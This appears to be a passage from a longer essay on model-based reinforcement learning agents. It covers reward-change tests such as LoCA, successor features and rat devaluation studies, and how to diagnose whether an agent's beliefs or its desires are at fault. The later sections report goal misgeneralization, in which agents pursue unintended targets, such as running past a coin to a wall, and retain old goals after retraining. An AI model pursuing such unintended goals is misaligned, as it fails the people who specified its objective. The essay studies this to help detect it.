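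The greater drawback is that a frozen model can't learn from its mistakes. People completed 14 of 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's model, but inventory items were sometimes unclear or changed over time. If the policy came to rely on such a change, nothing in the last stage of training would correct the error. Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in 0.7% of its hour-long test episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%. It did better than any other agent in the comparison that learned only from recordings, so the low diamond rate is mainly due to how hard the task is without practice in the game.

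Blocking the reward gradients is a less drastic measure, and it hardly changed DreamerV2's median score. However, the reward predictor still depends on the encoder's output, and the policy's actions still determine the training data.

One compromise is to freeze only the encoder and decoder, so that the rest of the world model can still be corrected. In *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026) let trained agents keep learning during each test episode in a randomly generated maze. They updated the dynamics model, reward predictor, critic and actor, but kept the encoder and decoder fixed. In the largest two-dimensional mazes, this raised DreamerV3's score from 46.2 to 185.0. Updating the encoder and decoder as well gave 181.4. In a three-dimensional version, another agent scored 54.1 with them frozen and 53.8 with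 them updated, and freezing them cut the time per episode from 1.04 hours to 0.65.

These results suggest that an agent can correct its expectations without changing how it encodes what it sees. In DreamerV3, however, the encoder also takes in the memory vector, which comes from a part that is still learning, so even a frozen encoder's code may shift somewhat. The mazes were also new arrangements of familiar walls and objects. If a new level contained ice, and the frozen encoder gave icy and dry ground the same code, the dynamics model could not learn to tell from the current image which ground was slippery, however long it trained.

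## Changing the reward while the world stays the same

An observer can test whether an agent keeps its beliefs separate from its desires by changing the reward and watching what the agent does, without decoding its beliefs. An agent that keeps them separate should change its behaviour without relearning how the world works, while one that stores them together will have to learn its behaviour again. Psychologists ran this experiment on rats decades before MuZero existed.

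### Outcome devaluation in rats

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then created an aversion to one of the foods by making the rats ill after they ate it. For one group this was the lever's food, and for a control group it was the other food. When the rats returned to the lever, it no longer produced any food, so they could not learn by pressing that its product had become unpleasant. The rats with an aversion to the lever's food still pressed less than the control rats.

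If pressing the lever had been only a habit formed by past rewards, it should have been equally strong in both groups. The rats seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with how they now felt about the food. This procedure is called outcome devaluation.

In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for calling an animal's behaviour goal-directed. *GOALIATH*, a later theory of such behaviour, summarises the belief criterion as requiring evidence that the animal knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion as requiring evidence that it wants the outcome. Devaluation tests the desire criterion, but testing the belief criterion requires changing what the action does.

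*Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that fails such a test. The pigeon has learned to peck at a visual signal that comes before food. The experimenter then makes any peck cancel the food, and the pigeon eventually stops pecking. Food follows the signal again, and the pigeon goes back to pecking. This cycle can repeat indefinitely. A bird that knew its pecks cancelled the food would have no reason to start again just after getting food by holding back.

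A failed devaluation test is harder to interpret. Heyes and Dickinson accept that the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. For example, making a hungry rat thirsty changes how much it seeks sugar solution only if it has previously drunk the solution while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this could wrongly conclude that the rat was acting out of habit.

Devaluing an outcome may also affect the action nearest to it without affecting an earlier one. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar solution, then made some ill right after drinking it and others six hours later. The next day, the rats that had become ill right away performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just as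 often. In another experiment, rats performed the first action less only if they had tasted the solution again since their illness.

### The Local Change Adaptation test

Experiments of this kind inspired the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test for artificial agents, which van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The LoCA Regret*. The environment has two rewarded places, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. The agent can enter a small area around T1, called the T1-zone, but cannot leave it until the episode ends. The test has three phases, and the agent gets no signal when a new phase begins.

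| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where training episodes start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Only in the T1-zone |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Anywhere |

In Phase 2, the agent learns that T1 is now worth only 1, but it sees nothing outside the T1-zone. Its old knowledge of T2 and how to get there is still correct. An ideal model-based agent would combine that knowledge with the new value of T1 and head for T2 from almost everywhere as soon as Phase 3 begins.

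Suppose the discount factor is 0.97 and the agent is ten steps from both T1 and T2. In Phase 1, going to T1 is worth 4 × 0.97¹⁰, or about 2.95, and going to T2 is worth about 1.47. After the change, going to T1 is worth only about 0.74. T2 is now the better choice unless it is at least 23 steps farther than T1, so changing the reward at one end of the environment reverses the best action nearly everywhere.

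To score an agent, van Seijen and colleagues pause training at intervals in Phase 3, start the agent about halfway between the two places, and record the fraction of attempts, f, in which it reaches T2 in time. The LoCA regret is

regret = Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ) · Δ

where Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that always reaches T2 from the first evaluation on has a regret of 0.

In a simple grid, an agent that learned a table of transitions and rewards and replanned fully at every step had a regret of 0. Its regret was still 0 with a tenth of the learning rate, because the first two phases gave it enough time to learn anyway. Q-learning, a model-free method, had a regret of about 39,500 steps. The test therefore measures how well an agent applies old knowledge to a new reward, separately from how fast it learns.

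MuZero did better than a model-free agent but fell short of the ideal. van Seijen and colleagues tested it on a version of Mountain Car in which T1 is the top of the hill and T2 is a near standstill at the bottom. Its lowest regret was about 2,240 training steps, compared with 7,300 for the model-free method Sarsa(λ). Without the first two phases, MuZero with the same settings needed more training than Sarsa(λ) did, so it must have kept something useful from the old task. With other settings, MuZero's regret was as high as 6,120, and doubling its 50 simulations per move made little difference. PlaNet received no score because it could not learn the task, probably because reaching T1 or T2 takes 80 to 120 steps.

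### Four causes of failure

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). They compared the agent's average return with the best possible return in every phase, and called an agent adaptive if it came close to the best in both Phase 1 and Phase 2. They found four causes of failure, two in simple table-based agents and two that affect neural networks.

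One cause is stale values. Wan and colleagues compared two agents that learned the same kind of one-step model of a grid. After each move, one agent used its model to update the value of a randomly chosen state, and the other updated only the value of the state it was in. The two agents did about equally well in Phase 1, but only the agent with random updates redirected itself in Phase 2. The other mostly wandered back and forth and earned almost nothing. It did worse than a model-free agent that kept going to T1 and collecting the reward of 1.

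The agent wandered because its values were out of date. Its transition model was as good as before. The agent kept that model in a table, where an entry changes only when the agent tries that action in that state, so training inside the T1-zone could not have damaged the entries for the rest of the grid. An observer might still have called the wandering a capability failure caused by false beliefs about movement.

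Wan and colleagues think MuZero has a similar problem, although they did not run it. Its value targets include search values that it stored during play. During Phase 2, all new searches start inside the T1-zone, so the stored values for the rest of the environment date from when T1 was worth 4. Replaying those episodes trains the value head on the old values.

Another cause is a model whose predictions depend on the old policy. Suppose an agent in a corridor, with T1 to its right and T2 to its left, has learned always to go right. Its model predicts where it will be two steps from now, given only its next action. If the agent steps left, the model predicts that it will end up where it started, because its usual second step is to the right. No action seems to lead to T2, because the model's predictions include behavior the agent learned for the old goal.

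In van Seijen and colleagues' grid, a one-step model had a LoCA regret of about 1,700 steps, a two-step model 24,900 and a five-step model 34,800. When the models learned a single task from scratch, the five-step model was the fastest and the one-step model the slowest. Engineers who select agents by how quickly they learn one task might therefore favour models whose predictions partly reflect an old goal. MuZero's dynamics model takes every action as an input, so it does not have this fault in the same form.

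The remaining causes concern replay, the practice of storing past experience in a buffer and training on it repeatedly. Wan and colleagues trained PlaNet and DreamerV2 from images on Reacher, the simulated arm, with two fixed targets and a one-way boundary around one of them. Neither agent adapted in Phase 2, whether the researchers kept the old replay data or cleared it at the start of each phase.

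When the old data stayed in the buffer, DreamerV2's reward predictor kept overestimating the reward at T1 because it was still training on episodes in which T1 gave a reward of 4. The agent kept choosing the worse target even after much longer training in Phase 3. When the buffer was cleared, the predictor learned the right reward for T1, but its predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge while learning from new data.

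PlaNet's predicted rewards went wrong in much the same way. PlaNet has no value head or actor, so its failure cannot be due to stale values or a stale policy.

### Removing only the outdated rewards

An agent facing a changed reward has to forget the old reward at T1 and remember everything else. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a buffer that does this. When a new experience arrives and the buffer already holds enough experiences from nearby states, it deletes the oldest of them. To determine which states are nearby, the researchers trained a small network to place states that are one action apart close together.

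For PlaNet and DreamerV2, which train on sequences, the researchers kept the recorded movements and erased only the outdated rewards. Old visits to T1 could therefore still train the dynamics model on how the arm moves, without training the reward predictor to value T1 at 4.

Both agents now came close to the best possible return in Phase 2. The predicted rewards help explain why:

| DreamerV2's replay buffer | Predicted reward at T1 (true value 1) | Rewards elsewhere | Adapted? |
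|---|---|---|---|
| Large, ordinary | About 2.5 | – | No |
| Small, ordinary | About 1 | Forgotten, including T2 | No |
| Local forgetting | About 1 | Roughly right | Yes |

A prediction of 2.5 for T1 is higher than the true reward of 2 at T2. If the agent predicted T2's reward correctly, going to T1 was the right choice by its own estimates, and better planning or a better dynamics model would not have changed that.

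The repair suggests that DreamerV2's dynamics model, critic and actor could follow the new reward once the reward predictor had learned it. But the new buffer also changed which movements the dynamics model trained on, so the repair doesn't completely isolate the reward predictor's effect. The task was also fairly easy, with a target about 25 actions away on average, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that tasks with longer routes may require changes to planning too.

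In a small grid world, two agents with large ordinary buffers also came close to the best return in Phase 2 for a while, when their buffers held enough new data to correct T1 and enough old data to preserve T2. Their performance declined as more old data dropped out, so a single evaluation at the right moment would have made these agents look adaptive.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides the reward predictor itself. The agent groups states by their rewards, and in every run it formed three groups, for T1, T2 and everywhere else. Each group has its own reward output. When a reward doesn't fit a group's pattern, the agent discards that group's old data, freezes the rest of the world model and retrains only that group's output. PlaNet and Dreamer agents with this design adapted much faster than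 agents with the 2023 buffer, and needed about as much memory and time as ordinary versions.

The design suits the test very well because it divides the world in advance along the lines where the reward will change. Alver and colleagues also tried harder versions, with noisy rewards and with a T1-zone that became slippery in Phase 2, and report similar results. The slippery version is less demanding than it sounds. An agent with a frozen dynamics model cannot learn that the ground is slippery, but it doesn't need to, because the best plan from almost everywhere is to stay away from T1.

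### Related tests from 2026

The LoCA results for MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 date from 2020 to 2023, so they don't settle how well newer agents would do. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten properties that a continually learning agent should have. One is the ability to acquire knowledge before any reward makes it useful, then apply it once a reward does. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent shows all ten.

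*EVOKE* (2026) gives a policy the same situation with two goals that require different actions. Across 812 such pairs, the starting policy ranked a correct action first for both goals 19.5% of the time, compared with 0.3% expected from random choice. In more than half of its errors, it chose an action that was right for the other goal, much like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. After training that altered the goals and taught the policy to rank actions, it made this kind of error in 6.4% of decisions.

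Agents can also keep old goals after retraining. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned to pursue one object and then another. In new situations, they still favoured features of the first object, even those the second object lacked. The researchers inferred these preferences from what the agents pursued, so the result doesn't show which part of each agent preserved them.

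Other experiments keep the reward fixed and change the dynamics. The DreamerV3-based agents in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) took about 40,000 steps to adapt from a simulated car to a real one, and about 10,000 to adapt to a single change in how the real car moved. The researchers leave changes to the reward for future work.

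*Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) describes a method that is almost the reverse of the one with separate reward outputs. A DreamerV3 agent first learns with rewards. When the robot's dynamics change, the method retrains only the dynamics model and keeps the encoder and reward predictor frozen. In principle, this updates the agent's predictions of what will happen without changing how it values outcomes. But retraining may also change the internal representation that the frozen reward predictor takes as input, the same problem that made Nijjer's frozen actor fail.

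### What a failure shows

Failing the LoCA test doesn't prove that an agent mixes its beliefs with its desires. When DreamerV2 kept heading for T1, the experimenters had changed the reward, but the agent's reward predictor still overestimated the reward at T1. Similarly, a psychologist might make a rat thirsty and wrongly assume that this changes how much it wants sugar solution.

To find out which part is at fault, an observer can examine each one at the end of Phase 2:

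| Possible fault | Follow-up test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward predictor still reflects old rewards, or has forgotten T2 | Encode observations of T1 and T2 and read the predicted rewards | T1 scores higher than T2 |
| The dynamics model is wrong away from recent data | Give the model and the real environment the same actions along the route to T2 | The model goes wrong on a route that works in reality |
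| The value head or policy is stale | Freeze the world model and train a new critic and actor inside it | The new actor heads for T2 in the real environment |

If the reward predictor still gives T1 a score of 2.5, a new actor trained inside the model will learn to go to T1, and the observer will learn nothing about the old actor from the new actor's failure. The observer should therefore first train a new reward output on the existing latent states, using the current rewards for both places, and then repeat the test. If the agent now changes its destination, the old reward predictor was the main obstacle.

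Retraining the actor and critic gives clear evidence only when it works. If the new actor reaches T2, the world model must have contained enough accurate information to get there, so the problem was in the old actor or critic. If the new actor fails, the world model might be wrong, or the training might have gone badly, as it did when Nijjer retrained an actor by ordinary reinforcement learning.

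Search alone, with MuZero's value head and policy prior removed, would find T2 only if T2 were close. In Mountain Car, T2 can be 80 or more steps away, much too far for 50 simulations to reach. Failure there would show that the search was too short, and the agent's beliefs could still be sound.

People may also have stale policies. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) note in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel a strong urge to do things that they believe have no effect. They use cases like this to argue against theories that explain all behaviour with a single kind of state, prediction. An observer who inferred such a person's beliefs from their actions would get them wrong, and could make the same mistake with an actor that still runs to T1.

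### World models learned without reward

An agent whose world model never learned from rewards has no old rewards to unlearn. The simplest case is LeWorldModel, which plans towards an image of the desired outcome. To send it to T2 instead of T1, a user replaces the image, and the agent then plans towards T2 without any change to its network.

This is easier than the LoCA test in one important respect, because the user gives LeWorldModel the new goal directly. DreamerV2 had to discover from experience that the reward had changed, and it failed at that step. Success here would be evidence that LeWorldModel's world model can be used for more than one goal, but not that the agent can notice when its goal should change.

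Engineers can do something similar with a Dreamer agent if they block the reward and value gradients from shaping the latent state. They would freeze the encoder and dynamics model, label stored experiences with the new rewards, and train a new reward predictor on their latent states. A planner could use the new predictor immediately. If the agent uses a learned actor instead, engineers would also have to retrain the critic and actor in imagined rollouts before the agent's behaviour changed.

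A world model trained without reward can still fail to learn the route to a new goal if its recordings rarely show anyone taking it. The agent could then fail after the reward changes because of this gap, and the failure would look like attachment to the old goal.

### Successor features

Successor features, which Barreto and colleagues proposed in 2016, separate rewards from expectations in a different way. They build on the fact that a value is a sum of expected future visits multiplied by rewards. The agent describes each step with a list of features, φ, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

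r = w · φ

For each policy, it learns the discounted sum of the features it can expect after taking action a in state s:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ]

The value of the action under that policy is then

Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a)

The vector w contains what the agent gets rewarded for, and ψ contains what it expects to encounter. If the reward changes, the agent can update w and recalculate every value at once.

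In the LoCA test, one feature could be 1 on reaching T1 and another 1 on reaching T2. Suppose the agent is ten steps from each, with a discount of 0.97, and has learned a policy for going to each place:

| Policy | ψ | Value when w = (4, 2) | Value when w = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to T1 | (0.74, 0) | 2.95 | 0.74 |
| Go to T2 | (0, 0.74) | 1.47 | 1.47 |

When the agent reaches T1 in Phase 2 and receives 1, it lowers the first weight from 4 to 1. The second weight stays at 2, because the T2 feature is 0 in everything the agent sees there. The agent can now switch to the policy for T2 from anywhere, without planning or revisiting the rest of the environment.

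This works only if the agent already has a policy for reaching T2. An agent trained only on the Phase 1 rewards might have learned to go to T1 from nearly everywhere. Its ψ would then contain almost no expected visits to T2, even for a first step in that direction, because the agent would turn back toward T1. Changing w would lower the value of T1 and leave the agent with no better option. The features also have to distinguish whatever the new reward depends on.

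A change in the dynamics is harder for successor features to handle. Suppose a wall now blocks the only route to T2. The stored ψ is still (0, 0.74), so the agent still values going to T2 at 1.47, although the true value is now 0. Changing the weights can't fix this without also changing how much the agent values T2 in states from which it can still reach it. The agent has to relearn ψ for every state whose route went through the blocked spot. An agent with a one-step dynamics model would only need to correct its prediction for that spot and plan again.

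An agent with successor features could therefore pass a version of Adams and Dickinson's test but fail when its actions stop having their usual results. Its desires are easy to find in w, but ψ mixes facts about the world with assumptions about how the agent will behave. An observer has to change the dynamics as well as the reward to find out whether an agent has separate beliefs about what its actions do.

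## Diagnosing an agent that pursues the wrong goal

In the LoCA test, the experimenter changes the reward and gives the agent time to learn about the change. In the moved-coin test, the coin moves but the reward rule stays the same, and the agent gets no further training, so whatever sends it past the coin was already in the network when training ended. Langosco and colleagues looked for the cause in their agent's two parts, an actor and a critic.

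### What the coin agent's critic valued

The agent learned by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a model-free method, with an actor and a critic that took input from the same image-processing network. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels of the game CoinRun. Touching the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode. In training, the coin was next to the wall at the right end of the level, but in the test levels it was at a random reachable place.

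The agent did not completely ignore the moved coin. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often. When they put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the failure became much rarer.

To find out what raised the critic's value estimates, Langosco and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and averaged the critic's output for each kind. The values were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also calculated how strongly each pixel influenced the value. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the coin sometimes stood out too, so they accept that the coin may have had some influence.

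They then made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases in which the actor reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. If it had shared the critic's apparent preference, it would have stopped at the wall or returned to it after passing through. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic learned to value the wall and the actor learned to move right. Both parts read the same image features, so they must have used them differently.

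The critic's lack of response to the coin is weaker evidence than it seems, because a critic estimates the return under the current actor, and this actor runs past coins. If the actor would touch a coin in the middle of a level only one time in twenty, that coin adds just 0.5 to the expected return, and a critic that hardly reacted to it would be correct. The high value at a wall with no coin beside it is a clearer error, since no reward is coming. This error has two possible explanations. The critic may assign value to the wall itself, or it may treat the wall as a sign that the agent is about to touch a coin, which was always true in training.

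This agent has no reward predictor that could score the coin and the wall without counting what follows them, and no dynamics model that might predict a coin at the far end. The experiment is good evidence that an actor and a critic can fail in different ways, but it doesn't show whether the critic's mistake is closer to a false belief or a misplaced desire.

### AlphaZero, which is given the rules

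AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, searches using the real rules of chess, so it can't be wrong about where a move leads. Its value head learns to predict the result of the game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tried to express the value head's output in terms chess players use.

They took 100,000 positions from human games and counted how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one side had than the other. They then fitted

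v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is the difference in the number of one kind of piece, each w is a weight, and b is a constant. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, the range of the value head. After 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values players give the pieces, about five pawns for a rook and about nine for a queen.

The researchers repeated this with six scores that the chess program Stockfish calculates. Material and space had a measurable weight after 2,000 training steps, but king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about 32,000 steps. The sixth score, imbalance, ended with a weight of about zero. A probe could recover imbalance from the network's early layers but not from the last layer before the value head, so it apparently played no direct part in the evaluation.

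Even when an agent has the correct rules, its value head still contains expectations about how the players will use them. McGrath and colleagues found signs of this in the errors of a probe they trained on AlphaZero's network to reproduce Stockfish's overall score. In all 12 of the most extreme cases where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. The network seems to have counted the capture before it happened. McGrath and colleagues suggest that it has to look ahead a little because AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange of pieces.

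Knowing that AlphaZero has the correct rules doesn't show whether it pursues queens as a goal or only as a means of winning. Suppose it can checkmate immediately, or take a queen first and checkmate later. The game's result is the same either way, so training doesn't favor the quicker win, and taking the queen is little evidence of which goal it has.

Some of AlphaZero's preferences don't come from the rules or the training target. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, many players now think that Black's two main replies are equally good. Two training runs with the same rules and training target produced networks that gave one of these replies, the Berlin defence, probabilities of 92.8% and 5.5%. Someone who watched only the first network might have concluded that it had a goal that the Berlin defence served especially well.

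McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero's network without its search. Their method finds correlations, so they did not show that changing a position's mobility score would change the value the network assigns it. They looked mainly for concepts people already have, and most of the patterns they extracted from the later layers remain unexplained, so a list of what AlphaZero values in human terms is probably incomplete. A follow-up, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searches for concepts that go beyond human chess knowledge.

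### The moved coin in a Dreamer agent

A Dreamer agent has the parts that the coin agent lacked, but as of December 2026 no published study appears to have examined, part by part, a MuZero or Dreamer agent that pursues the wrong goal. Zhang probed and edited world models, but not to explain a wrong goal. Nijjer traced a Dreamer agent's failure to its actor, but that agent had forgotten a task. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* studies unintended goals, but in model-free agents and only through their choices. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests whether world models still predict well when behaviour serves a new goal, and finds that the failures have mixed causes, including the representation, the dynamics and the structure of the task.

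The following diagnosis is therefore hypothetical. Suppose DreamerV3 has trained on the original levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, and in a test level it runs past a coin in the middle. Whether DreamerV3 would fail this way is an open question.

The observer would first check whether the latent state encodes the coin. They could make copies of a level with the coin in different places, or with no coin, and train a probe to tell the resulting latent states apart. Studies of two model-free agents suggest that the latent state may or may not encode the coin.

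Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a PPO agent on the original CoinRun levels and let it ask an expert for help when the coin moved. To find out how well any rule for asking could do, they trained two helper networks on the test levels to decide when to ask. The helper that received the screen as input asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that received only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges.

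Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. The evidence is good but indirect. Many of the moved coins lay on ledges, so asking near ledges worked well, and the helper may have gained little from learning to use a faint trace of the coin. The features also came from the network's second-to-last layer, and earlier layers may have held more information about the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a separate agent, which collected the coin more often than a policy that couldn't detect it would have.

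Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found the opposite in another of Langosco and colleagues' agents. This agent was trained to find cheese that was always near the top right-hand corner of a maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner. Yet 11 of the 128 channels halfway through its network tracked the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely action at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the action changed in 11%.

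The researchers could often redirect the agent by raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations. So the maze agent detected the cheese and acted on that information, but sometimes still ran to the corner. Its choice depended partly on distance. The researchers could predict the choice 82.4% of the time from three measures of how far the cheese was from the corner and from the agent, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

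DreamerV3 seems more likely to resemble the maze agent, because it learns to reconstruct its observations. A decoded picture might still omit something as small as the coin, especially since DreamerV3's reconstructions quickly get worse on unfamiliar data (*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, 2025). The observer would therefore also want a probe.

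The observer next checks the agent's predictions by rolling out two courses of action, going back to the coin and running on to the wall, and comparing both with the real game. If DreamerV3's continue predictor indicates that the episode will end at the moved coin but the reward predictor outputs no reward, the world model has learned part of what the coin does. That would be evidence against the idea that it fails to recognise a coin in the middle of a level.

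The rollout towards the wall could be even more informative. If the decoded pictures show a coin at the far end, where there is none, the agent has a false belief about the level. That alone might not explain why it ran past the nearer coin, because touching either one ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.997, a coin worth 10 is worth about 9.9 from five steps away and about 8.6 from fifty. Running on would therefore have the higher predicted value only if the model also predicted a risk of at least about 13% of dying on the way back to the nearer coin, which a false belief about one jump could be enough to produce.

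Errors of this kind are plausible because turning back towards a coin in the middle of a level combines a familiar object with familiar movements in a way the agent has never seen. The world models in *AnyGoal* had trouble with new combinations even when their training had covered the states and actions separately.

The observer can then read the reward predictor's scores in four situations: the coin beside the wall, the coin alone, the wall alone, and neither. Training covered only the first and last. If the coin alone scores about 10 and the wall alone about 0, the predictor learned the intended rule. If the scores are reversed, it learned to predict reward for the wall instead. It may also have learned to require both, in which case the coin alone and the wall alone would each score close to 0, and the predictor would not explain why the agent runs to the right.

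Interpreting DreamerV3's critic requires the same caution as interpreting the coin agent's, because a low value beside the coin might accurately predict that the actor will run past it. The observer can avoid this problem by bypassing the critic, forcing the imagined actions towards the coin, and adding up the predicted rewards until the predicted end of the episode.

Finally, the observer can check whether the actor follows the scores. They can compare the actor's choice with the higher-scoring rollout, then change the coin's position in the latent state and see whether the actor changes direction, as the maze agent did. If the actor still runs right, it has probably learned a habit.

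But an actor can also contain its own predictions. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) partly reverse-engineers a model-free network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban. The network stores planned moves as activity at positions on the board. It extends these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, using weights that encode how each action changes a position. Those weights are part of a transition model inside the policy. If DreamerV3's actor contained something similar, a false prediction in the actor could make the agent run past the coin, even if DreamerV3's dynamics model didn't contain the same error.

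### From readings to verdicts

The table shows what the observer could conclude from several patterns of answers. "High" and "low" refer to the reward predictor's scores for the coin alone and the wall alone.

| Pattern | Latent state and forecasts | Coin alone | Wall alone | Does the actor follow the scores? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced coin | The latent state puts the coin at the far end | High | Low | Yes | **Clear:** false belief about where the coin is |
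| Imagined coin | The latent state has the coin in the right place, but the model predicts another at the far end and exaggerates the danger of going back | High | Low | Yes | **Clear:** false beliefs about what the agent will find and what its actions will do |
| Missing coin | No trace of the coin | Low | High | Yes | **Ambiguous:** the agent can't recognise the coin, or never had a use for it |
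| Valued wall | Correct | Low | High | Yes | **Ambiguous:** the reward predictor is at fault, but this could be a false belief about reward or a desire for the wall |
| Two targets | Correct | High | High | Yes | **Ambiguous:** the agent wants both, or takes the wall as a sign of reward |
| Stale critic | Correct | High | Low | No, it follows the critic, which prefers the wall | **Ambiguous:** the critic's values combine expected events with rewards |
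| Independent actor | Correct | High | Low | No, and it departs from the critic too | **Ambiguous:** a habit, an aim of the actor's own, or false beliefs within the actor |

Further tests can narrow down the causes of some of the ambiguous patterns. If the coin is missing from the latent state, an engineer can retrain the agent with an extra output for the coin's position, as in the check for the red and blue rooms. If the problem seems to be in the actor, the engineer can train a new one inside the frozen world model, as after the LoCA test.

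More tests won't decide what to call the valued wall, because a reward predictor both estimates rewards and selects targets.

A real agent may have several faults at once. In Langosco and colleagues' agent, the actor ran through the place that the critic valued most, much like the independent actor in the table. But the critic was wrong too, so an actor that followed it would have stopped at the wall without the coin.

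### Realism and interpretationism

These verdicts assume that we can tell what an agent believes and wants by examining its inner parts. Representational realists accept this because they think beliefs and desires are inner states with their own contents and causal roles, so the right facts about an agent's internal structure can settle which ones it has. Interpretationists, such as the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, think an observer assigns beliefs and desires together to the whole agent, choosing the combination that makes the best sense of what it does.

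Ngo and colleagues define a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to favoured outcomes. This definition is close to realism. They cite AlphaZero as an agent that learned robust representations of outcomes, including king safety.

The realist's best argument is that inner differences can matter even when behaviour has been the same. Two agents might have run past the coin in every test so far, one because its latent state misplaces the coin and the other because its reward predictor scores the wall highly. If engineers correct the encoder, the first agent will turn back for the coin and the second will keep running. Someone who had only watched them could not have predicted this difference. Mini and colleagues, however, knew which activations in the maze agent tracked the cheese, so they knew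 which one to raise to send the agent elsewhere.

Davidson's case against this begins with how we explain actions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, someone flips a switch because they want the light on and believe the switch will turn it on. The belief doesn't explain the action without the desire, and both make sense only within a wider system of attitudes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he held that there is no underlying mental reality to study apart from this kind of interpretation.

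Joint training gives the argument some force, because a reward predictor's weights have no meaning without the encoder. A realist can reply that the predictor and encoder together represent something, such as "coin", and that both are inside the agent.

Richens and colleagues describe the same dependence formally. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from the policy and a world model, and their own method recovers a world model from the policy and the goal. An interpretationist starts with the policy and has to infer the world model and the goal together, whereas a realist hopes to read one of them directly, which would make the other easier to infer.

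Dennett's best argument, in a passage that appears in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, compares a Martian who predicts human affairs by tracing every physical event with an Earthling who predicts them by asking what people believe and want. The Earthling's predictions come true even when events take detours, which looks like a miracle to the Martian, who doesn't think in terms of belief and desire. The pattern the Earthling uses is objective, and someone who knew only the physical details would miss it. For Dennett, a system is a believer in the full sense if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. An observer who knew all of the coin agent's weights but hadn't noticed that it reaches the right-hand end past almost any arrangement of pits and enemies would be in the Martian's position.

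Researchers already attribute goals in this way. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) attributes a goal to a model in a new setting if the model does nearly as well as possible on some non-trivial task there. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* gave each of 108 maze agents 276 different pairs of objects to choose between. From some of an agent's choices alone, the researchers worked out a score for each object. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, although nothing in training had required the agents' preferences to be so coherent.

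However, these scores don't separate what an agent believes from what it wants. If an agent that learned to seek red crosses goes to a red diamond, it may want red things, or it may have mistaken the diamond for a cross. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a game in which agents can pick up shields against monsters. If an agent keeps collecting shields when no monsters are left, it may want the shields themselves or it may expect more monsters, as with the mouse and its keys.

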